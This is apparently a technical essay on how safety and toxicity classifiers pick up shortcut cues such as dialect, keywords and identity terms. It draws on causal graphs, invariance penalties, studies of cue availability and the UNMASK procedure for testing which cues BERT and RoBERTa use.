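A filter that perfectly detects true harm fails the same test, because it flags 36% of the posts labelled toxic in dialect A (100 of 280) and 69% in dialect B (100 of 145). The conditional penalty would therefore apply to this filter but not to the biased one.

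According to the theorem, this is the wrong penalty. The text came before the recorded label and there was no selection, so the signature is f ⊥ Z. The correct filter passes because it flags 10% of posts in each dialect, while the biased filter fails because it flags 28% in one dialect and 14.5% in the other.

A filter can have the right signature and still be the wrong filter. Suppose a third filter copies all the labels in dialect A and, in dialect B, flags the 145 posts labelled toxic plus 135 harmless ones. It flags 28% of posts in each dialect, so it passes. It also agrees with 93% of the recorded labels, compared with 89% for the filter that detects true harm. A developer who trains for accuracy on these labels and applies the correct penalty could therefore end up with the third filter.

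Better labels help much more. If fluent speakers relabelled the posts, Y would represent true harm, which precedes the text, and the signature would be f ⊥ Z given Y. The biased filter would violate this signature because it flags 20% of harmless posts in one dialect and 5% in the other.

### Adding a keyword search

Now suppose the developer gathers only posts that contain a word from a list. The listed words appear in 80% of harmful posts in either dialect, 25% of harmless A posts and 10% of harmless B posts. Every harmless post that the annotators wrongly flag contains a listed word. In dialect A these are mostly words friends use with each other, while in dialect B many have innocent meanings, like "bird" in the Hatebase collection.

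None of the theorem's cases applies to this dataset. The text was written before it was labeled, which rules out the case where the label comes first. The search selects which posts are included, which rules out the case that allows only confounding. The remaining case requires a purely spurious association, but here the wording affects the label even when we know a post's dialect and whether it is harmful.

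*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends the theory to more graphs. It matches label bias with f ⊥ Z, as above. When posts are selected by the content of their text, which is roughly what a keyword search does, the matching condition is calibration, or Y ⊥ Z given f(X). Calibration means that among posts with the same prediction, the same share of each dialect is labeled toxic.

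They also give a test based on the paths in the graph, which shows what happens when label bias and a keyword search occur together. The search opens a path between harmful content and dialect that doesn't go through the label, so neither f ⊥ Z nor f ⊥ Z given Y is a valid signature. Label bias adds a path from dialect to the label that doesn't go through harmful content, which rules out calibration. The numbers agree. A filter that is always right about harm fails all three tests:

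| Check on the gathered posts | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the filter flags | 80 of 305 (26%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |
| Posts that it flags, among those labelled toxic | 80 of 260 (31%) | 80 of 125 (64%) |
| Posts labelled toxic, among those it doesn't flag | 180 of 225 (80%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |

Many public moderation datasets have both problems, so developers who use them cannot rely on any of the standard signatures. Using a random sample would make f ⊥ Z apply again, and using labels from fluent speakers would do the same for calibration.

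### Passing the test without being invariant

Even where a signature applies, it is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because opposite changes in individual scores can cancel out. Suppose dialect has no common cause with anything else, and a filter flags 10% of posts in each dialect. The filter might flag 10% of writers only when they use dialect A and a different 10% only when they use dialect B. Its decisions would then depend on dialect for 20% of writers, even though the flag rates are equal.

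Fawkes and Evans prove that this problem is general. No set of independence conditions limits how often a yes-or-no classifier changes its answer. Anthis and Veitch describe their conditions as equivalent to invariance, but they assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel. A penalty can create such cancellation because it rewards a model for making the averages match.

Fawkes and Evans also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant classifier can use only features that the attribute doesn't influence. If dialect affects every word of a post, the only invariant classifiers are those that give every post the same score. But "almost all" refers to models with arbitrary probabilities, and language is a special case because people can express the same intention in several dialects. Exact invariance may still be unrealistic, so it makes sense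 to measure how much scores change when the dialect changes.

### When the data change

Invariance is useful for accuracy as well as fairness. Eisenstein illustrates this with a simplified set of restaurant reviews, in which each review concerns pizza or sushi and is positive or negative. The probabilities of the four combinations depend on a number α between −1 and 1:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
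| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

Changing the food in a sentence doesn't change whether the review is positive, so the label is invariant to the food. But the food and the label are correlated whenever α isn't zero. With α = 0.6, 40% of reviews are positive about pizza, 40% are negative about sushi, 10% are negative about pizza, and 10% are positive about sushi. A classifier that uses only the food is right 80% of the time. If the reviewers' tastes reverse and α becomes −0.6, the same classifier is right 20% of the time.

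A classifier that also reads the rest of the review may do no better. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, show how an ideal classifier combines a cue with other evidence when the two are independent given the label. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. The classifier takes the log-odds that the relevant content supports and adds

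log [P(cue | Y = 1) / P(cue | Y = 0)].

Suppose the adjectives in a review indicate the right label 75% of the time. They contribute log 3, or about 1.10, toward one label, and the food contributes log 4, or about 1.39. When the two conflict, the food's larger contribution determines the label, so the classifier makes the same decisions as one that uses only the food. After the reversal it is right 20% of the time, while a classifier that uses only the adjectives is still right 75% of the time.

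Veitch and colleagues derive a guarantee from this observation. Suppose the training data and the new data have the same causal graph and the same share of each label, and differ only in the confounder or the selection rule. Then the invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier on the new one. This holds for label-first data without further conditions. For text-first data, the association must be purely spurious and must come from confounding alone or selection alone. If it comes from confounding, the confounder's effect on the label must also simply add to the effect of the attribute-free part.

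Moderation data often violate the requirement about label shares, because collecting posts by keyword search makes abuse much more common in the dataset than on the platform where the filter will run. The guarantee also applies to the recorded labels, so it does not protect against mistakes annotators make everywhere.

When labels are biased, a test on data with the same bias can make an invariant classifier look worse than it is. Anthis and Veitch added an artificial attribute to an income dataset and altered some labels for one group. On the biased data, an ordinary classifier was 82.8% accurate and an invariant one 77.0%. On data with the original labels, the invariant classifier did better, at 82.0% against 80.3%.

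### When invariance is not the best choice

The guarantee covers only comparisons between invariant classifiers. A classifier that isn't invariant can perform better in every setting, because an invariant classifier can't use the shared part of the text even when it is useful.

Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the text is a single signal that appears only when Y and Z are both 1. In moderation, this could be a coded threat that exists in only one dialect. The threat would not appear in the text if the writer had used another dialect, so a filter that is invariant to dialect has to ignore it and give every post the same score. If half the posts are harmful, that filter is right half the time. A filter that flags the coded threat never flags a harmless post, so it is right at least half the time, and 75% of the time if half of the harmful posts are in the dialect.

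This problem disappears if the association is purely spurious. Veitch and colleagues show that the best invariant classifier in that case also has the best worst-case performance across the permitted changes, provided that every value of the attribute in the data occurs with more than one label (a positivity condition). A dataset in which every post in some dialect is toxic would violate this condition.

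Whether invariance is desirable is a judgement about the task. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) made this judgement explicit for chatbot prompts. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and trained for invariance only on the pairs where it shouldn't.

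### Do the matching penalties work?

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on BERT, a language model from 2018, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment they created the attribute themselves, flipping a coin for each review to decide which of two meaningless endings to attach to common words such as "the". They then selected reviews so that the endings correlated with whether the rating was high or low. True counterfactuals were easy to produce because swapping the endings changes nothing else in the review.

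The data were label-first, so the conditional penalty was the one to use according to the theory. With that penalty, swapping the endings changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the marginal penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and sensitivity was low only when accuracy dropped sharply.

A second experiment used sentiment as the attribute, with star ratings as a proxy. For text-first data, the models predicted whether shoppers found a review helpful. For label-first data, they predicted whether the product had a "clothing" tag. The researchers then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones, and vice versa, and measured how much the predictions changed. The matching penalty reduced the change in both cases. On the label-first data, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to sentiment than it was with no penalty.

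A plausible explanation is that 30% of the training reviews with one sentiment had the tag, compared with 70% of those with the other, so even a perfect, invariant model would give the two groups different average scores. To make the averages equal, a model has to become less accurate or rely on sentiment, raising its scores for one sentiment and lowering them for the other.

The researchers also varied the correlation in the test data. Ordinary models lost accuracy sharply as the correlation moved away from its training value, and eventually fell below chance on the text-first data. Models with the matching penalty lost much less, though they were slightly less accurate on data like the training set. These results are less clean than those with the artificial endings because swapping adjectives is a crude way to change sentiment.

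The last test used MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs on which Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy. MNLI is label-first because crowdworkers wrote sentences to fit a given label, and they often used words like "not" for contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little loss of average accuracy, but the marginal penalty didn't improve worst-group accuracy. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer every time, which reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

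Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is right for every way an attribute can become associated with a label, so the penalty has to match the graph. In photographs of toys whose lighting was correlated with the type of toy, the correct condition gave 85.4% accuracy on new data, and the three incorrect ones gave between 72.7% and 79.7%.

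The best incorrect condition differed from the correct one only in ignoring each photograph's source. Source also matters for guard models, because their developers often combine annotated posts with synthetic prompts. If the sources differ in content, a developer should compare scores within each source. Kaur and colleagues add that you often can't tell from data alone whether an association comes from confounding, selection or an effect of the label, so someone who knows how the data arose has to supply this information.

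### Irrelevant cues and necessary ones

The word "not" in MNLI doesn't fit the theory very well. It correlates with contradiction partly because of the crowdworkers' habits, but removing it from a sentence can also change the correct answer.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes such cues by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the cue would change the label, in a text that has both the cue and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue would produce the label, in a text that has neither. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so it is irrelevant to whether the review is positive. Negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

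A classifier should ignore irrelevant cues, but it has to use necessary ones together with their context. Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks added to a sentence, with a necessary one, a large overlap between the words of two sentences. They balanced the data so that neither cue predicted the label, then trained a model on sentence pairs either with or without a cue and tested it on the other group. Exclamation marks made little difference to accuracy, but a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs because these require different knowledge. Erasing overlap from the model's internal representation also greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest examples, while erasing the exclamation marks didn't.

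Necessary cues are also harder to test. If we remove a "not" and the prediction changes, the model may have behaved correctly. We can instead keep the cue and vary the rest of the text, but this can make the examples harder in other ways. The same model scored 93.6% on MNLI pairs with high overlap where the second sentence didn't follow from the first, but 56.2% on such pairs from a special test set. The special set also required understanding grammar that is rare in MNLI, so the lower score doesn't measure reliance on overlap alone.

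For a toxicity filter, dialect is an irrelevant cue, while a slur is often necessary but not sufficient for a post to be an attack. Replacing the slur in an attack may make the post harmless, but adding it to a greeting between friends doesn't make the greeting an attack. The filter should therefore be invariant to dialect but not to the slur, and it should learn how the slur's meaning depends on context. Biased labels blur this distinction, because changing a post's dialect can then change its recorded label without changing whether the post is harmful.

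Correlations alone can't show which cues are spurious. Eisenstein considers reviews in which half of the positive ones and half of the negative ones use negation. Neither "isn't" nor "delicious" then predicts the label by itself, although changing either word would reverse the meaning of a sentence that contains it. Eisenstein concludes that a useful definition of spurious correlation requires knowledge of the task.

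### Candidates without a ranking

With that knowledge, a causal graph yields a list of cues that a classifier might misuse, and the changes that would expose each one.

| Candidate cue | What ties it to the label | A change that would break the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | Annotators misread the dialect | Labels from fluent speakers |
| "Football" | The search that found the posts | A random sample of posts |
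| "Gay" | Topics that attract attacks, and its use as an insult | A site where gay people discuss their own lives |
| A stock phrase in synthetic prompts | The model that wrote the harmful prompts overused it | Prompts from real users |

The stock phrase is what *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) calls a label-generated feature, a cue that appears because somebody wrote the text to fit the label. The study treats label-generated features, confounding and selection as separate sources of shortcuts in text classification.

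The graph doesn't rank the candidate shortcuts because its arrows have no numbers attached. The same graph fits a dataset in which a cue is almost useless and one in which it predicts nearly every label. Matton and colleagues' formula gives a number for label-first data, but it applies only to an ideal classifier and requires measuring how often the cue appears with each label. *UNMASK* (2026) notes that a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with the label.

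In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) kept the causal graph fixed and varied the data and the network size. They generated artificial data from two binary variables, the first of which influenced the second, and trained small neural networks to predict the first. When the task was easy, the networks ignored the second, misleading variable until about 99% of the training examples followed the correlation. When the task was hard but solvable, larger networks relied on the misleading variable less than smaller ones did. When noise made perfect accuracy impossible, larger networks relied on it more, especially if few examples broke the correlation.

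A graph of the training data can also miss a shortcut that the model already has. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned language models to judge solutions to maths problems, each followed by a user's opinion of the solution. One particular opinion accompanied 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. When they swapped these percentages in the test data, the models ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one in only 6% of pairs. The graph would have predicted this failure. But the same models ranked only 11% of pairs correctly without any fine-tuning, so they had already learned to agree with the user.

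## Which of the correlations in its data does a model take up?

Two datasets can have the same causal graph and still lead a model to different shortcuts. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli et al., 2023) illustrates this with pictures of digits that a model must sort into even and odd. In one dataset, every even digit comes with a composite number in the corner and every odd digit with a prime number. In the other, every odd digit comes with a white patch. Both datasets have the same graph, because the label determines what appears in the corner during training but not afterwards. A model will use the white patch because it is easier to recognise than the shape of a digit. But telling primes from composites is harder than the original task, so the model will ignore the extra number and read the digit.

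Murali and colleagues tested this idea by placing one image above another. The bottom image showed what the model was supposed to recognise, and the top image was a cue that matched the label perfectly in training. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and then blanked out the top image to see what the model had learned from the bottom one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Cue (top) | Intended content (bottom) | Easier to learn | Accuracy without the cue |
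|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes and cars | Coats and dresses | Intended content | 99.0% |
| Digits | Coats and dresses | Cue | 50.8% |
| Aeroplanes and cars | Japanese characters | Intended content | 98.3% |
| Digits | Japanese characters | Cue | 50.5% |
| Aeroplanes and cars | Digits | Intended content | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters, one marked with a white patch | Digits | Cue | 68.8% |

Accuracy was about 99% or higher in all six cases when the cue was present, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The last result varied widely between runs.

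The researchers measured difficulty by prediction depth. For each image, they applied a nearest-neighbour classifier to every layer of the network and recorded the layer after which its answer stopped changing. The average depth was 2.2 layers for digits and 6.8 for aeroplanes and cars.

How hard a correlation is to learn depends on the model as well as the data, and a causal graph of the data does not describe the model. Suppose a white patch appears in the left corner of images of even digits and the right corner of images of odd ones. An ordinary network can learn which corner goes with which label, but a network that cuts the image into pieces and disregards their positions cannot, so the patch is harmless to it.

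### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a cue. **Predictivity** is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data. **Availability** is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input and use it.

To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. Each tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other, so its sign is a guess at the label y. Predictivity is the probability that this guess is right:

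ρ = P(sign(z) = y).

The model doesn't see the hidden numbers. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and the α's are amplification factors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input without making it more informative. Repeating a feature has the same effect, so a dialect that shows in every line of a post may be more available than one that shows in a single word. The researchers also made features less available by passing them through layers of a random network, which the model then had to undo.

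Amplification would not change the answers of a statistically optimal classifier, so Hermann and colleagues used one as a baseline. They measured how much more closely a model's answers followed the shortcut than the core feature, then subtracted the same figure for the optimal classifier, because it may also make some use of the weaker feature. They call the difference shortcut bias.

In their experiments, the core feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, the networks preferred it. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. In one series of tests, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's amplification. An optimal classifier would give the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as this shortcut, but the networks favored the shortcut, and deeper networks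 did so more. Linear networks had relatively little bias towards the shortcut, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

According to a theorem in the same study, the feature with the larger product α × μ has more influence in a wide two-layer network with ReLU units (common nonlinear units that output zero for negative inputs). Here α is the feature's amplification and μ is the average size of the hidden number, which rises with predictivity. Because μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, the less predictive feature has more influence if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times as large. The proof relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size, so this threshold isn't a practical rule.

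The pattern also appeared in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to recognise waterbirds and landbirds, and varied how well the background predicted the type of bird. As the background became more predictive, the model's accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would have. Making the bird larger or removing the background's colour reduced the problem, even though neither change affects how well the background predicts the label.

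### Why networks learn easy cues first

Two theoretical studies from 2026 examine how availability works during training. One uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes a network's output on another. If thousands of posts share a cue, a step on any one of them changes the output for all of them, so the network learns the cue quickly.

The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns across the data that the network learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ that determines how fast the network learns it. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the error along each pattern decays as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time.

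Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculate these eigenvalues for a linear network and data that form clusters. Examples that share a shortcut form a large cluster, and the few that lack it form small ones. If the directions from the origin to the cluster centres are at right angles, the eigenvalue for cluster k and the size of its weight in the trained network are

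λ_k = v + π_k m²  and  w_k = π_k m / (v + π_k m²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters.

Suppose one cluster contains 90% of the examples and another 10%, with m = 1 and v = 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1.0 and 0.2, so the network learns the larger cluster's pattern five times as fast. The weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so the larger cluster still has more influence after training. If v is only 0.001, the weights are almost equal. The lasting bias therefore comes from the variation among examples within each cluster. Hermann and colleagues prove that there is no bias in linear networks, but their theorem concerns amplification rather than cluster size and assumes that this variation is small.

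Lim and colleagues also propose a way to measure availability in real networks, by checking how closely a set of labels matches the kernel's leading patterns. In a pretrained image classifier, the labels that a shortcut would give had higher availability than the true labels, both for the bird photographs and for celebrity portraits. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained model's predictions on test images, so this result explains a shortcut they had already found. They add that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

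The other study, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), follows a nonlinear network through training. Each example is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples (here λ is not an eigenvalue), and the remaining numbers are noise.

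The network's weight on the shortcut starts to grow exponentially almost at once, because the third number is useful by itself. The weights for the true rule also grow exponentially, but they lag well behind early on. Once the network classifies most examples correctly through the shortcut, those examples add almost nothing to the loss and hardly change the weights. Only the examples where the shortcut fails could still move the network toward the true rule, and there are too few of them.

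LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough (λ much smaller than 1/log d), a network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when the network trains on about as many examples as it would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

More exceptions can change the outcome. In simulations with 100 inputs, networks learned the true rule when λ was large enough, although they kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. The researchers also analyse a simplified case with one neuron, in which the true rule grows at the rate

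2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the true rule grows less than a quarter as fast at 1%.

Moderation partly resembles this task, because a slur is an easy cue but whether it is an attack depends on the context. The cue fails on friendly posts that contain the slur and are labeled harmless. A causal graph shows that such posts are possible, but a developer has to count them to find out how common they are. However, neither study covers pretrained language models.

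### What pretraining changes

Most safety classifiers start as pretrained language models, which already represent many properties of a text before any training on harm labels. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) define a feature's extractability as how easily it can be decoded from a pretrained model's internal representation. They found that extractability, together with the evidence in the fine-tuning data, predicts how much the fine-tuned model uses the feature. Extractability corresponds closely to availability, and the evidence in the data to predictivity. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to models trained on rewards.

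A model may have learned a better feature and still not use it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes classifiers built on networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. When both features predicted the label well, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one.

More pretraining can make the intended feature easier to use. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model, on sentences that fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. The models could learn to prefer the grammatical rule, but only after pretraining on a lot of text.

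*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this with a simple kind of network that has one adjustable path for each input. Many settings of such a network fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, and training selects the one with the lowest total penalty. Using an input usually adds a smaller penalty if pretraining already relied on it. How much smaller depends on how large the weights were at the start of pretraining and how they were divided between layers. With one extreme division, pretraining has no effect on which setting is selected. Two developers with the same data and causal graph could therefore get different shortcuts because they initialised their models differently, though the theory has not been applied to safety classifiers.

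Reward models are a more direct example. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on the Llama and Gemma families of language models and found systematic differences in the values their scores favoured. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of data.

### Testing which cues a text classifier uses

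*UNMASK*, an automated procedure by Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava, is the closest test of these ideas on ordinary text classifiers. It looks for cues that correlate with a label, then checks which ones a trained model uses.

GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each pattern, such as "never" appearing in the second sentence, as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the procedure removes duplicates.

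A statistical filter then compares each cue with each label in a sample of 5,000 examples. It uses the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For example, if 83% of the texts with a cue have a label and a third of the other texts do, the odds are about 4.9 and 0.5, and the odds ratio is about 10. A cue must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test, then meet both conditions again on examples held back from the first test. The procedure keeps the ten cues that rank highest on a mixture of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

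In the last steps, the researchers check whether the trained classifier predicts the label associated with a cue too often when the cue is present but that label is wrong. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove the cue while keeping the correct label, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of each new version without seeing the original. The classifier counts as using the cue if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

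On MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns. Of the ten that remained, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six, and each model used the same patterns in all three of its training runs. The table shows six of the ten.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples with the cue | Examples edited | Models that used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Second follows from first | 3.5 | 88.5% | 106 | Both |
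| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% | 421 | Both |
| Second sentence more than 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.3 | 9.1% | 93 | Both |
| "There" or "is" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | 4.2% | 78 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 1.6% | 47 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% | 27 | None |

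The odds ratio is a poor predictor of which cues these models use, since neither model counted as using the cue with the highest odds ratio (10.01). Frequency is a much better predictor. Both models used all six cues that appeared in more than 6% of the relevant examples, and only BERT used the three that appeared in 1.6% to 4.2%. Lim and colleagues' theory would suggest this pattern, because common cues form large clusters.

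But rare cues also left fewer examples to edit, which made their effects harder to detect. Removing the rarest cue lowered the probability of a contradiction by 7.4 points on average, well above the 3-point threshold. With 27 examples, the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Every example with this cue also contains an ordinary negation. Both models used ordinary negation as a cue, and removing it had a similar effect (7.9 points). It therefore seems safest to leave open whether the models use the rarest cue.

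The evidence that RoBERTa ignores some cues is better. For the combination of "there" or "is" with "no" or "none", BERT's predictions changed clearly, while RoBERTa's showed no sign of an effect in 78 examples. Both models had the same training data, so a graph of that data could not have predicted the difference.

### Sentiment words and identity terms

Film reviews produced the opposite result. The filter again found ten cues in each of two datasets, mostly words like "superb" and "worst", with average odds ratios of about 5. Only 13 of the 20 cues appeared often enough to test, and BERT used none of those 13. Removing a cue changed the predicted probability by less than 1 point on average.

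Ravuru and Srivastava explain that such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. The edits also had to preserve the sentiment, and a long review usually expresses it in several places, so a model that reads the whole review should not change its answer when one word disappears. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on these words, but it comes from a single training run.

On CivilComments, the comments dataset in *WILDS*, the researchers removed the cues in a comment together and found that both BERT and RoBERTa used all ten. This removal lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 points. Six of the cues were groups of words that included identity terms for religion, race and sexual orientation. The others were words about social issues such as racism and sexism, frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot".

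These figures exaggerate the effect of each cue. If a comment contains both "Muslim" and "idiot" and the edit removes both, the fall counts towards each of them. The researchers therefore repeated the test on BERT, removing one cue and keeping the others. Nine of the ten cues still passed, and interjections failed. Insults had the largest effect, but they are often part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier that uses them isn't necessarily making a mistake. The evidence of a shortcut is stronger for the identity terms.

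RoBERTa's more extensive pretraining helped on a test designed to expose reliance on shared words, where RoBERTa scored 74.5% and BERT 52.4%. It didn't help with the shortcut in CivilComments, where RoBERTa scored 55.7% on the worst group and BERT 59.0%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that resists one shortcut will resist another.

### Cues in a reward benchmark

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for cues in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by comparing its preferred and rejected responses. They did not test a reward model, so the results concern only the benchmark.

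In the safety section, a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 in favour of the preferred response, and apologetic language had an odds ratio of 25.5. In the mathematics section, preferred responses were more likely to offer to solve the problem "step by step", and in the section on factual accuracy they were more likely to have headings. None of the 95 candidates passed the filter in the section on following precise instructions.

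Some of these cues are legitimate. A refusal is often the right answer to a request for personal information, so a good reward model should prefer it there. Other cues depend on how each section of the benchmark was built. In the section on staying focused, responses of more than 300 words were more likely to be the rejected ones (odds ratio 6.4). The researchers say that their procedure recovers known biases of reward models, including the link between length and reward, but in this benchmark greater length is correlated with rejection, so a reward model that favours long answers would lose points.

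### What editing can miss

An edit rarely changes only one thing. In one MNLI example, about temples in Nepal, a single edit removed four cues and also changed "but" to "and". If the model's prediction changes after such an edit, nobody can tell which change caused it. An edit can also change the meaning of the text. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label, but the check covered only five edits for each cue.

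Having to write each cue as a line of code is a bigger problem for safety classifiers. A short rule can count words or find "football", but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot capture topic or style. African American English is a combination of grammar, spelling and vocabulary, so the procedure would at best find some of its words. A developer who knows from the graph that dialect is a candidate shortcut would have to test it another way, for example by having fluent speakers rewrite posts.

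The procedure also starts from correlations, so a developer can't use it to find out why a cue goes with a label. It would treat "football" and "gay" the same way, although only the link with "football" came largely from a search.

### From a list of cues to a forecast

A causal graph can list the cues and show why each one correlates with the label, but predicting which cues a model will learn also requires measurements. Some of these come from the training data: how common each cue is, how well it predicts the label, and how many examples go against the correlation. For "football", a developer would count both the harmless and the abusive posts about football.

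A developer has to measure the availability of each cue in the pretrained model. They could train a simple classifier on the model's internal representation to detect the cue, train another to detect harm, and compare how easily each one learns. A cue that is easy to detect can still do little damage if harm is even easier to detect. Many individual words are probably easier to detect than an attack, because recognising an attack often requires context and an understanding of the speaker's intention.

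Cues that come from label bias need a different forecast. In the theories above, the core feature is enough to give the right label, or at least predicts it better than the shortcut does. But when annotators misread a dialect, a model can match more of the labels by copying their mistakes, even if it detects harm easily. Better pretraining may help it learn those mistakes.

The forecast should specify a model and a result that would prove the forecast wrong. For example, a developer might predict before training that replacing football in posts with another harmless topic will lower a filter's toxicity scores by at least 10 points, and that rewriting posts from African American English (AAE) into standard English will lower them by at least 5. If the scores hardly change, the forecast was wrong, even if both cues correlate strongly with the label.

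## Can a safety filter's shortcuts be forecast from its training data?

A developer who wants to forecast a filter's shortcuts can combine the graph, the counts and a test on edited texts in six steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of how the texts and labels came about, using records of who wrote, collected and labelled the texts.
2. For each candidate cue, list the paths that connect it to the recorded label without going through true harm. Label bias belongs on this list, even though the dialect really does affect the recorded label.
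3. Count how often the cue appears with each label, and how many examples go against the association.
4. Write down the errors to expect, with their direction, a rough size and a result that would refute the forecast.
5. Train the filter.
6. Change the cue in test texts, keep the rest fixed, and compare the errors with the forecast.

Suppose a language model writes the training prompts, phrasing most harmful ones as commands and most harmless ones as questions. The label then influences the grammar, as in other data where the label is chosen before the text is written. If 90% of the commands are harmful, the developer might forecast that the filter will flag harmless requests at least 10 percentage points more often when they are commands than when they are questions. The developer could test this by rewriting harmless questions as commands.

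### What data can and cannot test

A missing arrow often implies an independence that a developer can check. On the invented platform, the forum influences both dialect and attack, but no arrow connects those two, so they should be independent within each forum. If AAE posts in the politics forum contained more attacks than other posts there, the graph would be wrong.

A graph can pass this check and still be wrong. Suppose that dialect influences which forum people join, and that the forum influences how often they attack others (dialect → forum → attack). This graph implies the same independence and fits the same counts, but it predicts different effects from interventions. If everyone used AAE, attacks would make up 20% of posts under the original graph but 26% under the new one, where more people would join the politics forum.

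A graph in which dialect and attack both influence the forum is easier to reject because it implies that dialect and attack are independent in the pooled posts, but attack rates there differed by dialect (26% and 14%). In general, two graphs of the same variables imply the same independences if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Without further assumptions, such graphs cannot be distinguished with any amount of data.

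True harm is harder to account for because the dataset doesn't record it. In the earlier example of label bias, annotators marked 28% of posts in dialect A and 14.5% in dialect B as toxic, although only 10% of each were harmful. Perfect annotators would have produced the same counts if 28% and 14.5% of the posts really had been harmful. Training would produce the same filter in both cases, but a filter that copies the labels would wrongly flag 180 of the 900 harmless posts in dialect A in the first case and make no mistakes in the second.

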